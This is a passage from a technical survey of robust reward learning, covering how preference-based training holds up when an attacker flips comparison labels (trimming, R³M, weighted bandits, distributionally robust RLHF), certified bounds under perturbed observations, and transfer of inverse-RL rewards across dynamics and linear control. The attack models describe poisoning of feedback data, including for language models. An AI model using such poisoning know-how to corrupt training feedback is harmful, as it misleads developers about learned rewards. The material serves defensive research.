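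Trimming can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the owner picks the tiles in 953 of 1,000 comparisons, and an attacker changes 10 of those votes to the rug. Ordinary maximum likelihood then gives a rug penalty of 2.81. Trimming 1% removes 10 votes for the rug and restores the estimate to 3.00. But if the attacker instead changes 10 votes for the rug to the tiles, the ordinary estimate is 3.26, and trimming worsens it to 3.57. Even without an attack, trimming raises the estimate to 3.25, because it removes some of the owner's honest mistakes, and the estimate depends on how often those occur.

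The confidence set contains every reward whose average log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the fitted reward's, where

$$\zeta=6\varepsilon H\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{HN}{\delta}.$$

More data shrink the second term but not the first. With 1% corruption, ten steps and ten features, the first term is 1.9. A reward of zero everywhere gives each answer a probability of one half, so its average log-likelihood is at most $\log2\approx0.69$ below that of the fitted reward. The zero reward is therefore always in the set, and under it no policy is better than the reference policy, so pessimistic planning can't guarantee any improvement. By this formula, the data can rule out the zero reward only if corruption is below about 0.37%. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) derives a similar bound for several agents, with 8 in place of 6.

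### Three bounds and the coverage they need

When the data cover every feature direction, the method can skip the confidence set and plan directly with the fitted reward. With weaker coverage, it needs all four steps and its bounds are weaker. The table omits constants that depend on the choice curve, and its last column shows only the power of $\varepsilon$.

| Coverage | Requirement | Bound on the loss | Scaling at 1% corruption |
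|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The data vary by at least an amount set by $\xi$ in every feature direction | $\dfrac{H^3+\sqrt{Hd}}{\xi}\,\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
| Relative condition number | The data vary in the directions that the target policy uses, up to a factor $c$ | $H^2d\sqrt{c\,\varepsilon}+H^{5/4}d^{3/4}(c\,\varepsilon)^{1/4}$ | $\varepsilon^{1/4}=0.32$ |
| Generalised coverage ratio | As above, and the target policy's average features avoid poorly covered directions, as measured by $\nu$ | $\nu H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt\varepsilon=0.1$ |

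Uniform coverage helps less than it appears to in the last column. The $o(1)$ in the exponent stands for an extra factor of $e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$, which is 8.6 at 1% corruption. This raises 0.01 to 0.086, almost as high as the 0.1 in the last row.

The fourth root comes from the planner. To find the worst reward in the confidence set, the program needs the rate at which the best achievable return changes with the reward. In the second setting, the planner returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so the program estimates this rate by comparing the values for many nearby rewards, which magnifies the planner's errors. For the third setting, Mandal and colleagues built a planner that also returns the policy's average features, which give the rate directly.

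The horizon and the number of features matter more than the power of $\varepsilon$. With $H=d=10$ and all other constants equal to 1, the third bound is about $3{,}162\sqrt\varepsilon$, which falls below 1 only if the attacker changed fewer than one comparison in ten million. The second bound also requires on the order of $H^{3/2}d^5/\varepsilon^3$ comparisons, or about 3 trillion in this example at 1% corruption. The experiments are preliminary simulations in a grid world, so they don't show how the method would work on a language model.

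Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the bounds in an earlier version of Mandal and colleagues' work were either suboptimal or had gaps in their proofs. The current version is from July 2026.

### A separate error term for each comparison

Another approach keeps every comparison but lets the program explain some of them away. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own error term $\delta_i$. If the annotator chose clip $z_i$ over clip $z_i'$, their method, R³M, minimises

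$$\sum_i\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(z_i)-r(z_i')+\delta_i\big)+\lambda|\delta_i|\Big].$$

A large $\delta_i$ can account for a surprising label without any change to the reward. The penalty keeps $\delta_i$ at zero for labels that the current reward already predicts well. For the others, the best value is $\log(1/\lambda-1)-[r(z_i)-r(z_i')]$.

R³M caps the influence of each label. When a label contradicts the reward, the gradient of its loss with respect to the reward difference can reach a magnitude of 1 in ordinary maximum likelihood, but only $\lambda$ in R³M. This creates the same problem as trimming, because an honest mistake looks like a corrupted label. With $\lambda=0.1$ and the 1,000 uncorrupted comparisons, R³M infers a rug penalty of 5.3.

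Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for one-step problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions, both finite. If an attacker corrupts $s$ of the $n$ comparison labels, the squared error of the learned reward, weighted by the data, is at most of order $(s+SA)/n$. This matches the rate for clean data as long as $s$ is no larger than $SA$. If the attacker corrupts a fixed 1% of labels, the square root of this bound stays near 0.1, ignoring constants, no matter how many comparisons the learner collects. The result doesn't cover the policy trained on the reward.

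The theorem also gives no reason to prefer R³M to ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem uses a penalty corresponding to $\lambda=1$ in the formula above. Raising $\delta_i$ by one unit always improves the log-likelihood by less than 1, so every $\delta_i$ is zero and the two methods are identical.

The evidence for R³M therefore comes from its experiments. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on labels computed from the true reward, with three kinds of error. The first added random noise, the second gave too much weight to the end of each clip, and the third, which is closest to an attack, flipped the labels of the clearest comparisons. The table shows returns for the third kind as a share of the return from training on the true reward.

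| Labels flipped | Half-Cheetah, ordinary | Half-Cheetah, R³M | Ant, ordinary | Ant, R³M | Hopper, ordinary | Hopper, R³M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

R³M did better in every setting across all three kinds of error, except the first Half-Cheetah setting in the table. But many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs, and neither method performs well when 25% of labels are flipped. The experiments also used true return, which a developer can't observe, to choose each method's settings.

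They also combined R³M with DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on public datasets with no added errors. A judge model preferred its answers to those of the starting model 64.1% of the time in dialogue, compared with 59.9% for ordinary DPO. For summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. Filtering out suspicious comparisons and retraining did slightly better on summaries, at 62.6%, but took twice the computation.

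### A limited number of flips during learning

An online learner uses earlier answers to choose its next question, so a false label can affect the questions that follow. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, limit this effect in one-step problems by giving less weight to comparisons the learner knows little about. Each comparison has a weight of $\min(1,\chi/u)$, where $u$ measures how poorly earlier questions covered it. With these weights, $C$ false labels can shift the estimate by at most $\chi C$ in a suitably weighted norm, so setting $\chi$ in proportion to $1/C$ keeps this bound constant as $C$ grows.

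Their algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds is of order $(d\sqrt T+dC)/\kappa$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the choice curve. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, which holds even for an algorithm that is given $C$.

If $C$ is unknown, the learner has to guess how many flips to tolerate. A guess of $\sqrt T$ doesn't change the order of the regret when there is no attack. Over a million rounds, it protects against up to 1,000 flips, or 0.1% of the labels. If the attacker makes more, the guarantee gives no useful limit on regret. Di and colleagues cite a proof that this trade-off is unavoidable against an attacker who sees the learner's choices.

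Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, extend the weighting to tasks with several steps and to learners that care about bad outcomes. Their objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. In each of $K$ episodes, the learner runs a policy, and a person compares the result with a fixed reference run. An attacker sees the honest answer and may flip it, up to $C$ times in total. If the transition probabilities are known and the rewards are linear and suitably scaled, the regret is

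$$\tilde O\Big(\frac d\kappa\sqrt{\frac K\alpha}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}\Big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning from limited data and the second is the cost of the attack. Focusing on the worst 20% of runs can make an error in one of those runs count five times as much, which is why the second term contains $1/\alpha$.

Dividing by $K$ gives the average regret per episode:

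$$\frac{d}{\kappa\sqrt{\alpha K}}+\frac{d}{\kappa\alpha}\cdot\frac CK.$$

As $K$ grows, the first term always vanishes, but the second vanishes only if the number of flips grows more slowly than the number of episodes, as when $C=\sqrt K$. If the attacker flips 1% of labels throughout, then with $d=2$ and $\kappa=\alpha=0.2$ the second term stays at 0.5 per episode, ignoring constants. Di and colleagues' lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid a lasting loss of this kind in their one-step setting.

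Ni and Lai tested the method for 6,000 episodes on a two-step problem with two reward features, nine possible first actions and $\alpha=0.2$. The attacker had 20 flips and used four strategies (greedy, random, truth-aware and misleading-target). Average total regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 with weighting, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally. When the learner also had to estimate the transition probabilities, the ranges were 3,559 to 3,630 and 5,943 to 6,026. The attack strategy made little difference, which suggests that most of the regret came from the algorithm's built-in caution.

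A learner that ignored the possibility of corruption sometimes had lower regret than either version, but with 80 flips and known transitions, its confidence sets excluded the true reward at some point in all ten trials. The robust learner's sets contained the true reward throughout every trial, but it needs a correct upper bound on $C$ in advance.

### When preferences shift

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider honest data that don't match how people will use the model. Their method fits the reward that has the lowest prediction loss under the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training data:

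$$\min_r\ \max_{D:\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(D,D_{\text{train}})\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_D\big[-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))\big].$$

Here $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred to $y^-$ for prompt $x$. The total-variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In each batch, the program moves a share $\rho$ of the weight from the comparisons the reward predicts best to those it predicts worst, then updates the reward. A second stage trains the policy in a similar way, with extra weight on the prompts where the policy does worst.

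Distributional robustness gives more weight to the comparisons that fit worst, whereas trimming discards them. With $\rho=0.01$ and the 1,000 honest comparisons between tiles and rug, the distributionally robust estimate of the penalty is 2.81, and trimming 1% gives 3.25. If the comparisons that fit worst are corrupted, distributional robustness increases their influence. A developer therefore has to decide whether surprising labels are more likely to come from an under-represented group or from an attacker.

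The guarantee for the reward stage assumes that the true reward is linear in known features, which makes the loss convex. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.1 of the lowest worst-case loss takes on the order of 100 steps with about 1,000 comparisons each, if $\rho=0.1$ and the reward parameters have norm at most 1. This guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, for which the program keeps the best model it finds. The policy stage needs further assumptions, including that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation.

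In experiments with language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, robust training improved the reward models' average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, most clearly on reasoning. The algorithm can only reweight comparisons already in the training data, so it can't account for kinds of prompts that never appear there.

### Perturbed observations at run time

Certificates for perturbed observations apply after training. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, assume a fixed policy and a given reward function. At each step, an attacker adds an error $\delta_t$ to the state the policy observes, but the true state doesn't change. The certificate is a lower bound on performance for every sequence of errors whose total size is within a stated budget.

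The method adds Gaussian noise to each observation, so a small deliberate error changes the distribution of observations only slightly. This limits how much the distribution of whole runs can change. For example, if the errors have a total length of one tenth of the noise's standard deviation, they can change the probability of any outcome by at most 0.05. If returns lie between 0 and 10, the average return can then fall by at most 0.5. Li and colleagues use a related argument to certify a risk-averse score that penalises variable returns. In their experiments, risk-averse training generally raised the certified limit, but too much risk aversion lowered it again.

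The limit applies to return under the given reward, whether or not the learner inferred that reward correctly. In the earlier example, the owner's short-sighted demonstrations led the learner to infer a bonus of 5.1 for crossing the rug. Crossing is worth 14.1 under that reward, and a certificate might guarantee at least 13 even with a dirty camera, but the true return of crossing is only 6.

The certificate guarantees nothing about true return without a separate bound on the reward error. Neither trimmed likelihood nor R³M provides such a bound for states and actions that the comparisons don't cover.

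## Reusing a learned reward when the dynamics change

A policy that copies an expert's actions can fail when those actions have different effects. A robot that instead learns the expert's reward could in principle plan new behaviour for a worn wheel, a wet floor or another building. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when such transfer works. They call a learned reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of transition laws if planning with it achieves a true return within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum under every law in the set.

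Potential shaping is the main obstacle, because shaping terms that cancel under one transition law may not cancel under another. Rewiring the commands in the hall made the shaped reward fail, and a milder change can do the same. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip in the original hall, so that "move" leaves it in place but still earns the shaped reward of 9. If the wheels slip less than 21% of the time, planning with the shaped reward still gives the right policy. At 25%, the extra 9s outweigh the penalty for leaving the dock, so the robot shuttles forever. Its true return starting from the hall is then 0, compared with 8.7 for the best policy.

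### What a second environment adds

A demonstration under different dynamics can reveal a shaping term. In the rewired hall, where "stay" takes the robot to the dock, a maximum-causal-entropy expert with $\alpha=1$ and the original reward chooses "stay" 67% of the time. With the shaped reward, the expert would almost always choose "move". A few demonstrations from the rewired hall would therefore rule out the shaped reward, but no amount of data from the original hall can rule it out.

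Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition. Let $\mathcal U_P$ be the set of all shaping terms $V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]$ under transition law $P$. One expert's exact policy identifies the reward up to a term in that expert's $\mathcal U_P$. Two experts with the same reward but different transition laws $P^0$ and $P^1$ identify it up to terms that lie in both sets. Constant rewards always do, and they are harmless in endless tasks. Nothing else lies in both sets exactly when

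$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma P^0,\ \ E-\gamma P^1\,\big]=2S-1.$$

Here the matrix $E$ copies each state's value to every action in that state, and $P$ averages the values of the next states. Each block has $S$ independent columns, which span the shaping terms of one environment. Both spans contain the constants, so the rank is at most $2S-1$. The original and rewired halls reach this maximum, with a rank of 3.

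The two experts can even share an environment if they discount future rewards differently. Rolland and colleagues characterise when two different discount factors are enough, and factors of 0.9 and 0.8 would be enough in the original hall.

### The condition holds and the transfer fails

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it guarantees little otherwise, using an example with two states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The learned reward is the negative of this, $-1$ in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

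In the first expert's environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does, so the expert chooses actions at random under either reward. In the second expert's environment, the probability is 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for every $\beta>0$.

With $\beta=0.01$, the second expert chooses action 1 in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, while the negated reward predicts 49.8%. The learner would need about 49,000 visits to state 0 for that gap to reach two standard errors. Under the negated reward, the expert is only about 0.0001 short of optimal.

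Now the robot moves to a third environment, where action 0 in state 0 keeps it in state 0 and every other choice leads to state 1, which it can never leave. The best policy for the true reward scores 16.20, including the entropy bonus. The policy for the negated reward stays in state 0 about 96% of the time at each step and scores 11.39, a loss of 4.81. (The formula printed in the paper attaches the exception to state 1 instead of state 0. That version would give a loss of about 1.14, so it appears to be a misprint.)

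Some learners avoid shaping ambiguity by allowing only rewards that depend on the state alone. This restriction would not have helped here, because the true reward and its opposite both depend only on the state.

### Principal angles

The two experts' environments in this example differ enough to pass a yes-or-no test but are too similar to be useful with real data. Principal angles measure how much the environments differ.

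Two lines through the same point meet at a single angle. Two planes need more than one, as an open book shows. Both pages contain the spine, so the smallest angle between a direction in one page and a direction in the other is zero. If we set the spine aside and compare only directions perpendicular to it, we get the angle at which the book is open. The same procedure works in any number of dimensions. For subspaces $\mathcal V$ and $\mathcal W$, it finds the closest pair of unit vectors, then the closest pair perpendicular to those already found, and so on:

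$$\cos\theta_i=\max_{v\in\mathcal V,\,w\in\mathcal W}\langle v,w\rangle,\qquad \|v\|=\|w\|=1,\quad v\perp v_1,\dots,v_{i-1},\quad w\perp w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}.$$

For two transition laws, the subspaces are their sets of shaping terms. Both contain the constant rewards, so the first principal angle $\theta_1$ is always zero. The rank condition requires only that the second angle $\theta_2$ be above zero, however small, which means that the subspaces share only the constant rewards.

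| Pair of experts | Second principal angle | $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original hall and rewired hall | 56° | 4.5 |
| Original hall, discounts 0.9 and 0.8 | 3.3° | about 1,200 |
| Counterexample with $\beta=0.01$ | 0.37° | about 98,000 |

The last column matters because of a theorem for two experts. If each expert falls at most $\hat\varepsilon$ short of optimal under the learned reward, that reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to every transition law, with

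$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the entropy bonus and the size of the problem. The proof first shows that if an expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward, that reward lies in a strip of half-width $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}$ around the shaped copies of the true reward. With two experts, the learned reward must lie in both strips, which intersect in a diamond. The diamond's far corners are the half-width divided by $\sin(\theta_2/2)$ away from the true reward, so the diamond is very long when the strips are nearly parallel. The last step bounds the loss in any environment by the squared distance between the learned and true rewards divided by $2\eta$.

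Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large. For the two halls, with uniform starting states, $\alpha=1$ and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, their formula gives an $\varepsilon$ about $3\times10^{18}$ times $\hat\varepsilon$, even though the angle is a favourable 56°. Most of this factor comes from a term exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, which allows for actions that the expert almost never takes. Using a different regulariser, the Tsallis entropy, removes the exponential and lowers the factor to about $4\times10^{12}$, but only for an expert whose noise has that form. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult for an expert with no noise, unless the learner restricts the rewards further.

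### One expert and nearby dynamics

With a single expert, exact transfer can fail even for slightly different dynamics, but approximate transfer is still possible. If $D$ is the largest distance between two rewards in the class, a reward learned under $P^0$ is $\varepsilon_P$-transferable to $P$ with

$$\varepsilon_P=\frac2\eta\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\ D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P^0,P)\Big\}.$$

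Here the largest principal angle has to be small, whereas two training environments should have a large second angle. More demonstrations shrink only the $\hat\varepsilon$ term. In the hall, with unlimited data and the same class of rewards, this formula guarantees a loss of at most 1, out of a best possible return of about 10, only if the wheels slip less than about 0.7% of the time. The shaped reward from the start of this section, whose values are far larger than that class allows, still gave the right policy when the wheels slipped 20% of the time.

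Transition laws that are close together always have small angles, but very different laws can too. If the robot's actions have no effect, the shaping terms are the same whether it lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 or 0.25. All the angles are then zero, and a reward learned in one environment works equally well in the other.

### Finding a reward that fits every expert

To obtain a small $\hat\varepsilon$, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour minimise the sum of the $K$ experts' shortfalls. In each iteration, their algorithm finds and runs a near-optimal policy for the current reward in each environment, then updates the reward much as the single-expert methods do. It returns the average of all the rewards it tried. With high probability, the algorithm achieves $\hat\varepsilon$ with order $K^2/\hat\varepsilon^2$ iterations and, up to logarithms, order $K/\hat\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations from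 each expert.

For two experts and $\hat\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 40,000 iterations, ignoring constants, and each iteration requires solving two reinforcement-learning problems. For the two halls, combining this result with the transfer theorem means that guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 in return would take more than $10^{39}$ iterations. An engineer can use the theorems to understand which environments help, but not to decide when to stop iterating.

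Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested that qualitative prediction with an agent crossing a grid where wind pushes it one extra cell with probability $\beta$. They learned a reward from two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, who each provided between a thousand and a million demonstrations. They then used the learned reward under a south wind, and in still air with the action commands shifted round. Stronger winds made the second principal angle larger and, as the theory predicts, brought the learned reward closer to the true one and reduced the loss in both new environments.

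### Similar visits do not settle the reward

Zhao and colleagues measure similarity by where policies go instead of by what the reward leaves open. Suppose a log comes from behaviour policy $\pi$ under the old dynamics, and the policy to evaluate is $\pi'$ under the new dynamics. Their weak transferability condition requires

$$\frac{d_h^{P',\pi'}(s,a)}{d_h^{P,\pi}(s,a)}\le C$$

for every state, action and step $h$. The new policy may not visit any situation more than $C$ times as often as the log does. For a learner that explores the old environment itself, a second condition replaces the log with the most suitable policy that the old dynamics allow.

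Under the weak condition, on the order of $H^4S^2AC/\varepsilon^2$ logged episodes suffice, up to logarithms. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=1$, that is 1.6 billion. But as in the single-environment result, even this many episodes would not determine which feasible reward is the owner's.

If the log comes from a robot that picks actions at random in the original hall, $C$ is only 4 for the policy that goes to the dock and stays, so the log covers everything that policy needs. But the original and shaped rewards both remain feasible, and their optimal actions in the rewired hall are opposite. Zhao and colleagues also discuss an assumption from earlier work that every reward that explains the expert in the old environment also explains the expert in the new one. This would be enough for transfer, but it rules out by assumption the ambiguity that the second expert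 was needed to resolve.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) fix the potential by convention and study how estimation errors then spread. The obvious method learns the reward and then plans with it, so any error left from fitting the old environment's equations passes directly into the new reward. Their coupled method solves the equations for both environments together. Near the solution, this adds a correction that cancels the leftover fitting error, but not the error from estimating the old transition probabilities.

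They tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatments, using 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one. At the lowest noise level, coupling reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the resulting policies hardly improved, with regret falling from 0.171 to 0.168. The regret bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ when both datasets grow together, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The theory also takes the convention as given, so a better estimator cannot correct a convention that selects the wrong reward, as setting "stay" to zero did in the hall.

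### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If some pairs of environments are far more informative than others, a learner should choose where the expert demonstrates. Villin and colleagues consider settings where changing the environment is cheap and the expert's time is expensive, such as a laboratory that can vary the weight or friction of the objects a robot handles. Their reward is linear in known features, with weights $\theta$. The information that an environment $P$ provides is the matrix

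$$\mathcal H_P=\nabla^2_\theta V_P^\star(\theta),$$

where $V_P^\star$ is the best achievable return, including the entropy bonus. For a change $v$ in the weights, $v^\top\mathcal H_Pv$ measures how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond. It is zero for shaping terms.

Information from successive demonstrations adds up to a matrix $\mathcal H_k$. The information gain of $P$ is the largest ratio, over all changes $v$ that the available environments can reveal, of what $P$ would provide to what the learner already has:

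$$g_k(P)=\max_v\frac{v^\top\mathcal H_P\,v}{v^\top\mathcal H_k\,v}.$$

Once the learner has enough data, its loss in $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a quantity that is the same for every environment. The learner therefore has the most left to learn in the environment with the worst guarantee, so it requests its next demonstration there. Since these matrices depend on the unknown reward, the algorithm first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate.

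After this warm-up, the worst loss over the available environments falls as $d_\star d_U/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent reward directions that the environments can reveal together, and $d_\star$ is a related measure that accounts for noise. If the learner instead keeps cycling through the environments, their number replaces $d_U$ in the bound, so active choice has the better guarantee only when there are more environments than directions. If the target environment is outside the available set, any reward direction that no available environment reveals adds an error that more demonstrations don't reduce.

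The warm-up condition is far stricter than seems necessary in practice. With ten steps, features of length 1, a noise parameter of 1 and $d_\star=100$, it requires more than 20 million demonstrations. The experiments used 100 demonstrations, a third of them for the warm-up, and also tried active choice from the start.

In the main test, Villin and colleagues trained each learner on ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new ones. In a uniformly diverse training set, every pair of environments differed by a similar amount, while in an arbitrarily diverse set some environments were nearly redundant and others were unlike the rest.

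| Method | Loss × 100, uniformly diverse | Loss × 100, arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
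| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Behaviour cloning beat IRL when both learned from a single environment, so the learned reward transferred no better than the copied policy. Reward learning had an advantage only with several environments, and in the arbitrarily diverse set that advantage was slight until the learner chose among the environments. When all ten training environments revealed the same information, all methods performed about equally well on them.

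Active choice saved the most demonstrations in a second test with 100 random mazes, where the expert walked to one of three goals and waited there. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. Active choice often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good, so the learner can rule them out as goals. Both tests used simulated experts with a noise level the learner knew, and environments small enough to solve exactly.

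## Guarantees for linear and continuous control systems

A robot's joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many values. Sample bounds for finite environments grow with the number of states, so they become infinite for such a system. Proofs for continuous systems therefore need an assumption that makes data from one state informative about its neighbours, for example that the environment is a combination of known basis functions, changes smoothly from state to state, or is linear.

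### Basis functions and random checks

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, study a state that is a single number between $-1$ and 1, with finitely many actions. The learner knows the expert's policy and can sample the next state from any starting state. The density of the next state $s'$ has the form

$$P_a(s'\mid s)=\sum_{i,j}\phi_i(s')\,Z^{(a)}_{ij}\,\phi_j(s),$$

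where the $\phi_i$ are orthonormal functions, such as suitably scaled sines and cosines. The learner estimates a $k\times k$ block of coefficients by averaging products of basis functions over random transitions. A linear program then finds a reward under which the expert's action beats every other action by a margin at each point of a grid. A smoothness bound ensures that the expert's action also wins between the grid points.

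With a fine enough grid, the method needs on the order of $k^2\log(k/\delta)/\beta^2$ samples, where $\beta$ is the margin that the most suitable reward can achieve. As usual, it recovers one feasible reward, which may not be the owner's.

The theorem's conditions are restrictive. The absolute coefficients in each row of $Z$ must sum to at most some $\Delta$ below $1/(2\gamma)$. Because the probabilities of the next states integrate to 1, $\Delta$ is at least 1 in any orthonormal basis that contains the constant function, as the usual ones do. The discount factor must therefore be below 0.5. With $\gamma=0.3$, $\Delta=1.2$, ten basis functions, three actions, $\delta=0.05$ and a margin of 0.03 after allowing for the grid, the formula still requires 1.4 trillion samples of each action. Dexter and colleagues tested $\gamma=0.7$ and $\Delta=1.45$, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the failure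 probability still fell with more data in the way the formula predicts.

More dimensions make this much worse, since a grid with 40 points per dimension has about 4 billion points in six dimensions. Dexter and colleagues avoid the exponential growth only if the state splits into small groups of variables that evolve independently. The learner can then solve each group separately and add up the rewards. A robot arm doesn't split this way, because moving one joint changes the load on the others.

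Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, also allow continuous actions. They assume that states and actions are bounded and that small changes in either have only small effects on the cost and the next state. Their program looks for a cost $c$ and a value function $V$ such that the loss

$$c(x,a)-V(x)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(x')]$$

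is at least $-\varepsilon$ everywhere and has a discounted total of at most $\varepsilon$ along the expert's path. The expert is then within $\varepsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal, or $11\varepsilon$ when $\gamma=0.9$. The program also requires the losses to integrate to 1 over all states and actions, which excludes constant costs.

The conditions must hold at every state and action, so there are infinitely many of them. The program checks them only at randomly drawn states and actions and relies on smoothness for the rest. The number of checks grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^D$, where $D$ is the combined dimension of the state and action. An arm with six joints has 12 state variables (an angle and a speed per joint) and 6 motor commands, so $D = 18$ and halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 262,000 times as many checks. Kamoutsi and colleagues consider the method attractive for small and medium-sized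 problems.

### The linear quadratic regulator

Linear structure avoids this growth. In a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the state follows $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$ and the controller chooses commands $u_t$ to minimise

$$\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big).$$

The matrix $Q$ penalises deviations from zero and $R$ penalises effort. The best command is $u=-Kx$, where $K$ is the gain matrix. The inverse problem is to infer $Q$ and $R$ from the controller's behaviour. Even with 12 state variables, $Q$ has only 78 independent entries.

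Suppose a robot on a rail is $x$ metres from its dock and each command moves it by $u$ metres, so $x'=x+u$, with cost $qx^2+u^2$ per step. Write $Px^2$ for the lowest total cost from $x$. The best command minimises $u^2+P(x+u)^2$, which gives $u=-kx$ with $k=P/(P+1)$. Substituting this back gives $P=q+k$, and therefore

$$q=\frac{k^2}{1-k}.$$

For $q=1$ the optimal gain is 0.618, so each step removes about 62% of the distance. A learner that estimates the gain as 0.65, a 5% error, infers $q\approx1.21$, a 21% error. The controller is still stable, meaning the distance shrinks to zero, and its true cost rises by only 0.2%. The cost is flat near its minimum, so the extra cost grows with the square of the gain error.

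The difference is much larger for some costs. The table applies the same relative error in the gain to four values of $q$.

| True $q$ | Optimal gain | Inferred $q$ | Rise in true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.113 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.21 | 0.19% |
| 10 | 0.916 | 25.4 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.990 | none | 0.27% |

A large $q$ makes the robot correct almost the whole distance in one step, so its behaviour barely distinguishes a large $q$ from a much larger one. In the last row, the estimated gain is above 1, which no positive $q$ can explain, yet the controller works almost perfectly.

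A rough cost estimate can still be useful. Suppose the robot moves to a slope where its distance doubles at each step unless it acts, so $x'=2x+u$. With the copied gain of 0.65, the distance grows by 35% per step. Planning with the inferred $q$ of 1.21 gives a new gain of 1.635, and the resulting cost is only 0.04% higher than the best controller's.

### Costs with the same gain

With more state variables than commands, the gain may not determine the cost at all. Suppose a trolley has speed $v$ and position $p$, and the command changes only the speed, so $v'=v+u$ and $p'=p+v$. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the costs

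$$p^2+u^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-\alpha)\,p^2+\alpha\,(p+v)^2+u^2$$

lead to the same controller. This is potential shaping. Since $p+v$ is the next position, the right-hand cost only moves part of the penalty one step earlier.

This example comes from Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, who characterise the ambiguity exactly. With $R$ fixed as the identity matrix, a change $\Delta Q\neq0$ leaves the behaviour unchanged if and only if some symmetric matrix $\Delta P$ satisfies

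$$B^\top\Delta P=0,\qquad \Delta Q=\Delta P-A^\top\Delta P\,A,$$

and both $Q+\Delta Q$ and $P+\Delta P$ have no negative eigenvalues. The shaping potential is quadratic, and the condition $B^\top\Delta P=0$ restricts it to quantities that the current command can't affect immediately.

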